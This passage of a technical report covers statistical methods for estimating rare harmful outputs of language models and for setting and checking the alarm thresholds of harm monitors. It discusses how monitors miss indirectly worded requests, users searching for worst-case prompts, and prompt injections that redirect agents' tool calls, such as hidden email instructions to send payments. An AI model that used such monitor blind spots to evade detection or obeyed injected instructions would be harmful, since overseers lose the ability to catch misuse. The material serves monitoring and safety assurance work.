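**estimated probability of harm = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *Q*(*x*ᵢ), summing over the *k* answers**

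Here *h* is 1 if the judge considers answer *x*ᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, *P* is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and *Q* is the copy's.

If the copy differs too much from the original, the weights vary widely and the estimate is noisy. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or have the copy write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest. They choose the settings by searching on a tenth of the questions. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, a number from which plain sampling would yield 0.05 harmful answers on average.

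The comparison provides little evidence about estimates far below 1 in 10,000, because it used 10,000 plain samples per question as its reference and left out questions for which those samples contained no harm. The estimate will usually be too low if the original model produces some kind of harmful answer that the copy rarely writes. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside reviewers often lack.

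Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced much of this problem to language-model research as low-probability estimation. They fed random strings of tokens to very small models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They established the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running each model 4.3 billion times on each type of input, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

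Importance sampling over inputs gave the best results. The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates the probability in its tail, so it doesn't have to find an input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this advantage with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but it is easy to calculate how rare that code is.

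Importance sampling returns an estimate of zero when its search finds no failure, which is the worst possible error for a safety ceiling. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this often happens for the rarest outputs. They developed a form of activation extrapolation with less bias than Wu and Hilton's. But Wu and Hilton's method, which tends to overestimate, could score better when they penalised underestimates heavily, so a developer setting a ceiling would have reason to prefer it.

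Both studies predict single tokens, but real harm usually requires a whole answer. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of rare complete texts, using a small model trained on children's stories. They suggest making such estimates for a few prompts and combining them with Jones and colleagues' extrapolation method.

### The chance of at least one dangerous query

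Once the developer has estimated elicitation probabilities for a sample of queries, it can ask how likely a deployment is to include a query above some danger level τ. Let *F*(τ) be the share of queries at or below that level. If the *n* deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution, all of them stay at or below τ with probability *F*(τ)^*n*, so

**P(at least one query above τ) = 1 − *F*(τ)^*n***

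Suppose *F*(τ) is 0.99999, meaning that 1 query in 100,000 exceeds the danger level. The chance that at least one of 100,000 queries exceeds it is then 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or 63%. If *F*(τ) were 0.999999, the chance would be 10%, and if it were 0.9999, the chance would be over 99.99%. The chance therefore depends on the fifth and sixth decimal places of *F*(τ), which a sample of a few thousand queries can't determine.

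Angell and colleagues tested the formula on 309 of their questions. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each question 25 times, and used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm for all 7,725 rewrites. They measured *F* on a random 30% of the rewrites and used it to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

This was an easy test. The deployment set was just over twice the size of the test set, and a random split puts rewrites of nearly every question in both. Most of the "unseen" queries were therefore rewrites of questions that the researchers had already measured.

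Angell and colleagues also estimate *F* directly from the measured queries, without fitting a tail. If no test query exceeds τ, this approach sets *F*(τ) to 1 and predicts no risk, however large the deployment. By the rule of three, however, after about 2,300 independent test queries with none above τ, as many as 1 in 770 queries could still exceed it. At that rate, at least one of 100,000 queries would almost certainly exceed τ. The straight line used by Jones and colleagues gives an estimate between these two, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

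### Whether the tests have reached the tail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the Gumbel forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

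Jones and colleagues had found mostly overestimates. One possible reason for the difference is that they generated all their misuse queries on each topic by giving the same model the same instruction, while real prompts are more varied.

Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically how forecasting errors arise. Chance variation in the top test scores, combined with the usual way of ranking them, tends to make the forecast too high. If the tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast is too low when scores rise faster than the line towards the extreme, and too high when they level off. Finally, if the deployment contains a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set, the forecast can be far too low.

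Suppose 1 in 50,000 of the invented assistant's queries is of a kind that produces harm half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of containing one. A month's traffic contains about 200 of them, which produce about 100 harmful events, whereas the forecast was 13. All the other queries could fit the line perfectly and there would still be no sign of this kind of query.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that a fit to ten scores is sensitive to which queries are in the set. They propose testing how well each family of distributions fits, adding uncertainty estimates and updating the forecast with live traffic. Updating would help here because a month of scored traffic would include about 200 queries of the missing kind, though the harm would already have begun by then.

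Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model so that its tail follows the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main artificial settings, and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, since training may lower the score without making the model safer.

### When queries change or users search

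The forecast also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, but they hope that, for many kinds of risk, past traffic or a small beta test will be representative of future queries.

However, small changes in wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Grok-3's rewrites often did this, even though they were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to defeat safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that the worst of the 25 rewrites raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

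Schwarzer and Niekum measured how a shift between test and deployment prompts affects forecasts in a game where the prompts are attempts to extract a secret password from a model. When they drew the test prompts from only the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still have very different tails at a large enough scale. A developer therefore can't validate a tail forecast by checking that this month's traffic looks like last month's on average.

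The assumption that queries are random draws fails when users search for the worst one. In the forecast for the hypothetical assistant, the riskiest query in 10 million has a 16% chance of producing harm. If someone finds that query and 1,000 people copy it, they will get about 160 harmful answers, compared with the 13 forecast for all traffic.

Such a search may not take much skill. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 attempts at each of 100 sampled questions. It produced at least one harmful answer to 11% of the questions in their original wording, and to 61% in the worst of the 25 rewrites.

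Jones and colleagues simulated only adversaries who don't adapt to the model. As an alternative to forecasting, they consider having developers search for the worst queries themselves. In their view, such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, but can miss others because it explores the wrong kinds of query or stops too early. They suggest weighing the assumptions behind the search against those behind forecasting. For the invented assistant, the forecast of 13 events covers only users who come across a bad query by chance. To cover users who look for one, the developer also needs to estimate how many will try and how often they will succeed.

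## Setting and resetting the alarm threshold with an error guarantee

Audits and test attacks measure the miss rate at the monitor's current threshold. A developer can also choose an acceptable miss rate first, then look for a threshold that achieves it. Conformal methods do this for any monitor, whatever the distribution of its scores. They need a calibration set of sessions known to be harmful, and they assume those sessions are exchangeable with future harmful ones.

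### Choosing the threshold

The developer runs the monitor on *n* harmful sessions and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. Any session that scores below the threshold is a miss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for keeping the miss rate at or below a target ε. The developer picks the strictest threshold (the highest one, which flags the fewest sessions) for which

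**(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε**

With 300 test attacks and a target of 5%, the number of misses plus one can be at most 15, so the monitor may miss up to 14 of the attacks. The developer sets the threshold at the 15th-lowest score among the test attacks and flags every session that scores at least that high.

The 300 sorted scores leave 301 gaps, counting the one below the lowest score and the one above the highest. The rule works because the next harmful event's score is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps, if the scores are exchangeable and none tie. The monitor misses the event if its score falls into one of the 15 gaps below the threshold, which has a probability of 15/301, or 4.98%. The raw miss rate of 14/300, or 4.67%, is slightly too optimistic because the developer chose the threshold using these same scores.

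A poor monitor gets the same guarantee as a good one but raises more false alarms, and the rule does not limit how many. If 2% of the invented assistant's harmless sessions scored above the 15th-lowest-scoring attack, the monitor would flag 200,000 sessions a month instead of 10,000.

The rule also requires that lowering the threshold never causes more misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the error rate can be almost as bad as possible. A monitor on its own meets the condition, but the condition can fail if the developer counts an event as caught only when a reviewer confirms it. If the reviewers can read only 10,000 sessions a month, a lower threshold can produce more flags than they can read, and they may skip harmful sessions that they would have read before.

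### On average or with high confidence

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. With 300 attacks and 14 misses, about 46% of calibration sets would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%, and one in 20 would give one with a rate above 7.2%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues saw similar scatter when they applied the rule to a model that outlines polyps in medical images. They calibrated on 1,000 images and aimed to miss at most 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the miss rate must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

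The high-probability version replaces the left side of the rule with an upper confidence bound on the miss rate. With the Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence, the monitor could miss at most 8 of the 300 attacks, so the developer would have to lower the threshold to the 9th-lowest score. No more than 1 calibration set in 20 would then give a true miss rate above 5%, and the average true miss rate across calibration sets would be about 3%.

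The average version suits a developer who recalibrates often and cares about the total over many periods. A safety case for one deployment with one calibration set needs the high-probability version, because a threshold set from an unrepresentative sample would stay in place until the next calibration.

### How many harmful examples the guarantee takes

Even if the monitor misses nothing in the calibration set, the left side of the average rule is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 harmful examples. Meeting the target with 95% confidence takes 299 examples, because 0.99^*n* must be at most 0.05, as in the calculation for a record with no events.

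| Target miss rate | Fewest harmful examples, average guarantee | Fewest harmful examples, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With the minimum number of examples, the threshold can be no higher than the lowest score among them. If one indirectly worded request scores as low as a request for a recipe, the monitor has to flag every session that scores at least that high. To ignore one such outlier at a 1% target and 95% confidence, the developer needs 473 examples.

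Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* while calibrating a detector that checks the individual fields an AI agent fills in when it uses a tool, such as the recipient of an email. They wanted a separate 1% guarantee for fields that contain credentials, but their calibration sets held between 0 and 22 of these. Pooling six models gave only about 91, enough for a guarantee of about 3%. They had to group credentials with other high-risk fields, and the 1% guarantee covers that group as a whole. Credentials are a small part of the group, so their own error rate could be far higher.

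The invented assistant's 40 confirmed events aren't a valid calibration set, because they were all selected for scoring above the current threshold and so aren't exchangeable with future harmful events. If a developer used them anyway with a 5% target, the rule would allow one miss among the 40 and set the new threshold at the second-lowest score, which is higher than the old threshold. If the developer repeated this every month, the threshold would keep rising while the calculated miss rate stayed below 5%.

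### Thresholds for live monitors

Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions of the rule on monitors that score a model's output as it is generated. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model from Mistral worked through mathematical problems step by step. Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral's model solved 26%. The monitor was meant to flag wrong solutions, using scores from a separate model trained to judge each step.

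For harmful content, the researchers used two collections. The first is Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try over several turns to make a model misbehave. The safety classifier Llama Guard scored each turn. The second, FineHarm, contains single exchanges, and a small model trained on FineHarm scored them word by word.

The researchers compared a single threshold with the e-valuator, a more elaborate sequential test. At every step, the e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. It raises the alarm when this ratio passes 1/α. If the estimates are right, the probability that a successful run ever triggers an alarm is at most α, however long the run lasts.

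Most of these experiments set the threshold to limit false alarms. The simple thresholds stayed within their limits throughout, but one version of the e-valuator exceeded its limit at the two lowest settings with Mistral's model. On the mathematical problems, the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds, which raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through a solution.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful content in FineHarm but less than 80% in the red-teaming conversations, where Llama Guard had not been trained for the task. Replacing the step-by-step judge with the generating model's own word probabilities, which require no extra computation, lowered the catch rate from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm limit of about 30%.

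Schirmer and colleagues controlled missed detections in a separate experiment on only the mathematical problems. The miss rate stayed within its target, and to their knowledge no earlier tool for monitoring language models offered such a guarantee. But low targets caused many false alarms, and more for Claude than for Mistral's model. Claude makes about a seventh as many mistakes, so a calibration set of the same size contains fewer of them and the "+ 1" in the rule has a larger effect. Claude's mistakes may also be harder to detect.

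Even Claude's failure rate, 1 problem in 10, is thousands of times higher than the rate of harmful events that reviewers confirmed in the invented assistant's traffic. The experiment supports the rule when labelled failures are plentiful and come from the same source as the test data.

### Reweighting old examples

A threshold can fail soon after calibration if the mix of cases changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, let models answer science questions and abstain when unsure. They used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to set the abstention threshold so that at most 10% of the answers given would be wrong. When half the test questions were hard, Qwen3-4B exceeded that limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%.

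Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty removed the violations for both models. A monitor's developer can do the same for groups of inputs that can be recognised automatically, such as very long ones. But the developer can't set a separate threshold for indirectly worded harmful requests if the monitor can't tell them apart from harmless ones.

Another remedy keeps a single threshold but gives each calibration example a weight. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, published in 2019, introduced this method, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out its theory. The weight *w* is a ratio of densities: how common events like this one are now, divided by how common they were in the calibration set. The rule becomes

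**(total weight of misses + *w*ₙₑₓₜ) / (total weight of all examples + *w*ₙₑₓₜ) ≤ ε**

where *w*ₙₑₓₜ is the weight of the next harmful event. The developer doesn't know that event in advance, so the cautious choice is the largest possible weight. If all weights are 1, this is the original rule.

Of the 300 test attacks from before, 270 were blunt and 30 indirect, and the monitor missed 6, all of them indirect. The original rule gives 7/301, or 2.3%. If half of all harmful events are now indirect, each indirect attack gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each blunt one a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, for a total of 300. The left side becomes (30 + 5)/(300 + 5), or 11.5%. To get back below 5%, the developer has to lower the threshold until the monitor misses at most 2 indirect attacks.

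*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting also makes the result less reliable, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted examples by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the 300 attacks count for about as much as 108 equally weighted ones.

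A change in the base rate alone needs no reweighting, because it leaves the miss rate unchanged.

Finding the weights is hard because the developer has to estimate the density ratio, which the guarantee assumes is known. If the mix of sessions has changed but the same session is as likely to be harmful as before, the developer can estimate the ratio from unlabelled traffic. But reviewers confirmed only 4 harmful events per million of the invented assistant's sessions, so the estimate for harmful sessions would depend on a handful of examples. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of event that is missing from the calibration set.

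Salem and colleagues compared reweighting with fresh labels when they moved Llama-3.1-8B from one set of exam questions to another. Reweighted old examples let the model answer about 38% of the new questions. With 25 fresh labels and no old examples, it could answer none, because 25 labels are too few to guarantee an error rate below 10% at 95% confidence. It answered 56% with 100 fresh labels and 70% with 500.

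### Charging for the distance between distributions

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) takes a different approach, which needs no density ratio. The developer fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving recent events more weight, and accepts a weaker guarantee. The loss of coverage, which for a monitor is the possible rise in its miss rate above ε, is at most

**Σ *w̃*ᵢ × d(*R*(*Z*), *R*(*Z*ⁱ)), summing over the calibration examples**

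where *w̃*ᵢ is the example's share of the total weight, *R*(*Z*) is the list of scores including the next event's, and *R*(*Z*ⁱ) is the list after example *i* and the next event trade places. The distance *d* is the total variation distance, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any outcome. Under exchangeability, trading places changes nothing and the loss is zero.

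For a threshold that the developer leaves unchanged, Rahman and colleagues use a simpler version of the bound:

**new error rate ≤ ε + total variation distance between old and new cases**

This bound can be very pessimistic. If indirect requests rise from 10% to 50% of harmful events and their scores barely overlap with those of blunt requests, the distance is about 0.4. The bound then allows the miss rate to rise by 40 percentage points, although in the example with 300 attacks it would rise by only 8 points, from 2% to 10%. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar gap when they gradually added noise to their detector. A fixed threshold exceeded its 2% limit only once the distance reached about 0.41, where the bound allowed an error rate of 43%.

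*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is often much smaller. This distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of old scores below the threshold and the share of new scores below it. In one of the paper's examples, the new bound can guarantee 90% coverage, but the total variation bound can't at any setting. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also suits monitors better, because a monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful events that score below its threshold.

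However, the developer needs recent harmful events to measure either distance. With 100 events, it could estimate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance only to within about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same 100 events would be enough to recalibrate from scratch with a 1% average guarantee.

### Adjusting after every error

Adaptive conformal inference drops all assumptions about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the threshold respond to its own record. For a monitor, the method keeps a working target α(*t*) and sets the threshold so that a share α(*t*) of past harmful events would fall below it. After each new harmful event, it updates the working target:

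**α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + γ(α − err(*t*))**

Here α is the miss rate the developer wants, err(*t*) is 1 if the monitor missed the event and 0 if it caught it, and γ sets the step size. With α and γ both at 0.05, each miss lowers the working target by 4.75 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.25. Nineteen catches therefore cancel one miss, so the working target shows no net change when the monitor misses 5% of events.

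The working target can't drift away for good. Once it falls below zero the monitor flags everything and so can't miss, and once it rises above 1 the monitor flags nothing and so can't catch. It always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates then limits how far the average miss rate over *T* events can be from α:

**|average of err − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (*T* × γ)**

This bound holds for any sequence of events, even one that an attacker chooses. With α(1) = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the right side is 20/*T*. After 20 labelled harmful events it equals 1, so the bound is uninformative. After 1,000 events it is 0.02, so the average miss rate is between 3% and 7%. At 40 harmful events a month, reaching 1,000 would take 25 months.

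Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step of 0.005 in their experiments because large steps make the threshold swing. With that step, the bound after 1,000 events would still be plus or minus 19 percentage points. With the larger step, though, two misses in a row would take the working target from 5% to −4.5%, and the monitor would have to flag every session until it had caught about 18 more harmful events. At 40 harmful events a month, that means flagging roughly 4.5 million sessions.

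*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the others because it holds only on average over the stream. A monitor could miss every event in one week and still meet the long-run target.

In the original experiments, Gibbs and Candès predicted ranges for the daily volatility of share prices, aiming for the ranges to contain the true value 90% of the time. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed method fell well below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to it. Share prices suit the adaptive method well because the next day's price shows whether the prediction was right.

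### Misses that nobody reports

A monitor gets no such feedback. The update requires data on every harmful event, including those the monitor missed, but a missed event looks like any other unflagged session. If the developer updates only on confirmed events, the record never shows a miss and err(*t*) is always 0. The working target then rises by 0.25 percentage points with every catch and would reach 100% after 380 catches, at which point the monitor would flag nothing.

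Audits of unflagged traffic can supply some of the missing labels. But an audit that reads a random 5% of sessions finds only about 1 miss in 20, so each miss it finds has to count as 20. With γ = 0.05, a single discovered miss would then lower the working target by 95 percentage points. Dividing γ by 20 restores the old step size, but it then takes about 20 times as many harmful events for the long-run bound to be as tight. Misses discovered months later would also adjust the threshold to conditions that may no longer hold.

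Test attacks avoid the problem, because the developer knows which of them the monitor missed. The invented assistant's developer could write 299 new attacks whenever it wanted to reset the threshold for a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. But real events may be harder to catch than test attacks, which weakens this guarantee just as it weakens a catch rate measured on test attacks.

### Frozen and recalibrated thresholds in 2026

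Three experiments from 2026 compared fixed thresholds with ones that researchers reset or adjusted. Their main results limit errors as a share of everything the system lets through or handles, so they aren't miss rates. Confirmed harm is so rare in the invented assistant's traffic that a monitor that flagged nothing would probably meet any of these limits.

Salem and colleagues changed only the wording of the prompt. They calibrated Qwen3-4B's threshold for abstaining with a standard prompt and a limit of 10% wrong answers. When they switched to a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, 20.3% of the answers that passed the old threshold were wrong. Recalibrating the threshold on the new prompt reduced this to 6.7%, but the share of questions the model answered fell from 67% to 36%. With a third prompt, in formal academic language, the threshold didn't need to change.

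The researchers got their labels for free from the exam's answer key. A developer whose questions have no answer key would have to pay people to label examples, and the researchers estimate that each new prompt needs a few hundred. For a monitor, these would have to be examples of harmful behavior.

Even without a change of prompt, Qwen3-4B exceeded its limit in 11% of trials, although the method was meant to keep this to 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Random variation in the test questions may also contribute. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the error measure must fall as the threshold tightens, but the share of wrong answers among those given doesn't always do so.

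Rahman and colleagues studied agents that read untrusted text, such as an email with hidden instructions to send a payment to another account. Their detector scores each field of a tool call by how much more similar it is to the untrusted text than to the user's request, and blocks fields that score above a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of field, because the average error rate over all fields can be low even when the rate for dangerous fields is high. Fields that specify a target, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on the overall error rate would still allow an error rate of about 8% among them.

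The researchers then replayed recorded runs of six models under eight changed conditions, with new attacks or a different model, and an error limit of 2%. Separate thresholds for each type of field, frozen before the change, met the limit in every case, while recalibrated ones met it in 97.5%. The frozen thresholds let through no errors, so they were probably stricter than necessary. Recalibration used more of the 2% allowance and sometimes exceeded it. A single frozen threshold for all fields met the limit in only 57.5% of cases.

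Freezing a threshold was much riskier when attackers stopped putting the exact text they wanted copied in the material the agent read. A simpler frozen threshold then let through errors in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the threshold for each type of field cut the average to 0.04%, but only by blocking or altering 84% of harmless fields, because the scores now barely distinguished them from harmful ones.

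The researchers had these labels only because they planted the attacks themselves. A company recalibrating after deployment would need to know which fields real attackers had changed. Attacks affected roughly 85% to 94% of the target fields in these benchmarks. If attackers reached only 1% of fields, a detector that blocked nothing would still meet the 2% limit. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe a version that calibrates on attacked fields alone, which does control a miss rate.

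*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a specialised model, such as a hospital's medical assistant, where an automatic check labels every answer, so no separate labelling is needed. The method selects which answers to release and is meant to keep the share of failures among them near or below a limit α at every moment, not only in the long run.

For each possible threshold, the method keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer that the threshold would release, it multiplies this score by

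**1 − λ(failure − α)**

where "failure" is 1 if the answer failed the check and 0 if it passed, and λ is a positive number that the method chooses beforehand. Passes raise the score and failures lower it. If a threshold's true failure rate is always α or more, the score has at most a probability of δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The method therefore uses a threshold only after its score has passed that level, and it picks the most permissive one that qualifies. To allow for testing many thresholds at once, it divides δ among them.

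Khosravi and Huo tested ten methods on 16 sequences of medical and mathematical questions, which they ordered to be as difficult as possible for the methods. They ran each method on each sequence ten times and counted a violation if the method broke the limit in any run.

| Method | Sequences with a violation | Sequences in which it released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Huo's method | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
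| Conformal risk control, fixed threshold | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Reweighted conformal prediction | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Releasing every answer | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

According to the paper's abstract, only the new method both stayed within the limit and kept releasing answers in every test, but it released nothing in 9 of these 16 sequences. Adaptive conformal inference did badly partly because its guarantee covers only the long-run average, and the test was stricter than that.

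The new method did better in a test that resembles frequent model updates. In five settings with four models, Khosravi and Huo kept fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers while the method ran. The method never broke the limit in 100 runs, and it released at least half of the answers in each setting.

All of this depends on a check that gives a definite verdict on each answer. Khosravi and Huo also describe a variant that checks only a fraction of the answers, but they leave imperfect checks to future work. No such definite check is available for a monitor of harmful sessions. If an automatic rule could identify harmful sessions with certainty and little compute, the developer would use that rule as the monitor.

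## Detecting that an estimate no longer holds

Recalibrating a threshold takes labelled harmful events, which are scarce, so developers want to know when an old catch rate or threshold is no longer valid. Some tests compare new traffic with old and need no labels. Others track the error rate, which requires at least a few labels.

### Comparing new traffic with old

Labels usually aren't available at detection time, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out, so many detectors use only the inputs. A two-sample test compares a reference window, such as the sessions from the month of calibration, with a recent window to check whether both could have come from the same distribution.

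For a monitor, the simplest version compares the two sets of scores. Other versions compare the model's internal activity, which gives each session a long list of numbers *r*. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

**MMD² = ‖average of φ(*r*) over recent sessions − average of φ(*r*) over reference sessions‖²**

The function φ expands each list into many features, so the averages differ even when the two windows have the same centre but a different spread or shape. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell recent sessions from reference ones. If it does better than chance on sessions it wasn't trained on, the windows differ.

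With millions of sessions, these tests find differences nearly every time, because real traffic always changes a little. An influx of chemistry students would set off an alarm even if the monitor caught the same share of harmful events as before.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

A developer might instead compute an ordinary 95% interval for the error rate every week and raise an alarm when the whole interval lies above a limit. Each check then has a false-alarm chance, α, of up to 5%. After *t* independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^*t*, according to GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a Python library for measuring the performance of AI systems. With α at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm passes one half after 14 weeks and reaches 93% after a year.

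GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant that makes things up in 28% of conversations, below the 30% limit. Each week a model judges 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. The rate never changed, but the weekly intervals raised alarms in 4 of the 50 weeks.

Pooling all the data collected so far doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary bound with an allowed error rate of 10%. The actual error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded it when they recomputed the bound as data arrived. Dividing the allowed error rate among the checks restores the guarantee but makes the test weak. If each check gets half the allowed error rate of the one before, an overall rate of 5% leaves only about 0.005% for the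 tenth check.

### Evidence that stays valid at every look

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that people can check as often as they like. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has got worse. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality limits how lucky the gambler can get:

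**P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α**

With α at 5%, the developer raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test is at most 5%, however many times the developer checks.

Suppose a monitor should miss at most 5% of harmful events, and the developer wants to know if the rate has risen to 20%. After each labelled harmful event, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the outcome's probability under the 20% rate divided by its probability under the 5% rate. A miss multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a catch by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. If the true miss rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × (0.80/0.95) = 1, so the bet is fair.

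If the true rate is 20%, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

**0.20 × ln 4 + 0.80 × ln 0.84 ≈ 0.14 per event**

An alarm requires log wealth to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. The calculation gives an average of about 21 labelled harmful events to get there, but the real average is closer to 25 because the final miss usually pushes wealth well past 20. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. By the same calculation, telling a 10% miss rate from a 5% one takes about 145 events.

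These figures assume that the gambler bets on the correct new rate. A developer who doesn't know that rate can divide the starting wealth among bets on several different rates and add up the results. The guarantee still holds, but the alarm comes a little later. The events must also be independent.

### Long histories and CUSUM

This test is slow to detect a change after a long period of good performance. While the true miss rate is 5%, the gambler keeps betting on 20% and mostly loses. After 100 such events, the gambler's wealth is typically about 1/12,000 of its starting value. If the miss rate then jumps to 20%, the gambler first has to win back those losses, so detection takes about 90 events instead of 25.

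CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that avoids this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point:

***C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + *g*(*t*))**

Here *g*(*t*) is the logarithm of the betting factor, which is +1.39 for a miss and −0.17 for a catch. *C* is never below zero when the change comes, however long the good period lasted.

However, CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so its guarantee is about the average number of events before one, called the average run length. If 60 labelled harmful events arrive each month, one false alarm a year means an average run length of 720. Setting the alarm threshold at ln 720, or 6.6, guarantees at least that. Detecting a jump in the miss rate from 5% to 20% then takes at most about 50 events on average, or 25 days, during which the monitor misses about 10 events instead of 2 or 3.

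Tests that track an average since release are also slow to detect change. In GLIDE's second simulation, the weekly error rate started rising in week 16 and passed the 30% limit in week 18, but the average since the start didn't pass it until week 25. GLIDE's detector raised its alarm in week 38, when the weekly rate was already about 55%. It used a confidence level of only 70%, and a stricter setting would have raised the alarm even later. The ordinary weekly confidence intervals first raised an alarm in week 10, before the error rate had started to rise. GLIDE suggests averaging over only the most recent batches to make the test more sensitive to recent drift.

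### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal test martingales apply the same betting idea to the assumption that new and old data are exchangeable. A function gives each new example a score for how strange it looks, and the method records the share of examples so far that look at least as strange. If the data are exchangeable, this share *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects stranger examples can bet on small values by multiplying wealth by

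**1.5 − *p***

This factor averages 1 when nothing has changed. An example with *p* = 0.01 multiplies wealth by 1.49, and one with *p* = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Raising the alarm when wealth reaches 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The strangeness score can use the inputs alone or use labels as well, for example by measuring how far a prediction was from the truth.

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that exchangeability is the wrong thing to test, because many changes do no harm. They simulated a classifier under two slow drifts in the mix of classes, one that barely affected accuracy and one that caused substantial damage. The martingales behaved much the same in both cases and often raised no alarm. They also failed to detect a harmful change that came before the first observation, because they compare new data only with earlier data from the same stream. Even when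 they register a change, the evidence for it can fade as the new data come to look normal.

### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing for harm directly. Their method uses labelled examples to compute an upper bound on the model's original error rate. As labels arrive in use, it maintains a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. It raises an alarm when

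**lower bound on average error since release > upper bound on original error + tolerance**

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates. This holds however the data drift, provided the observations are independent.

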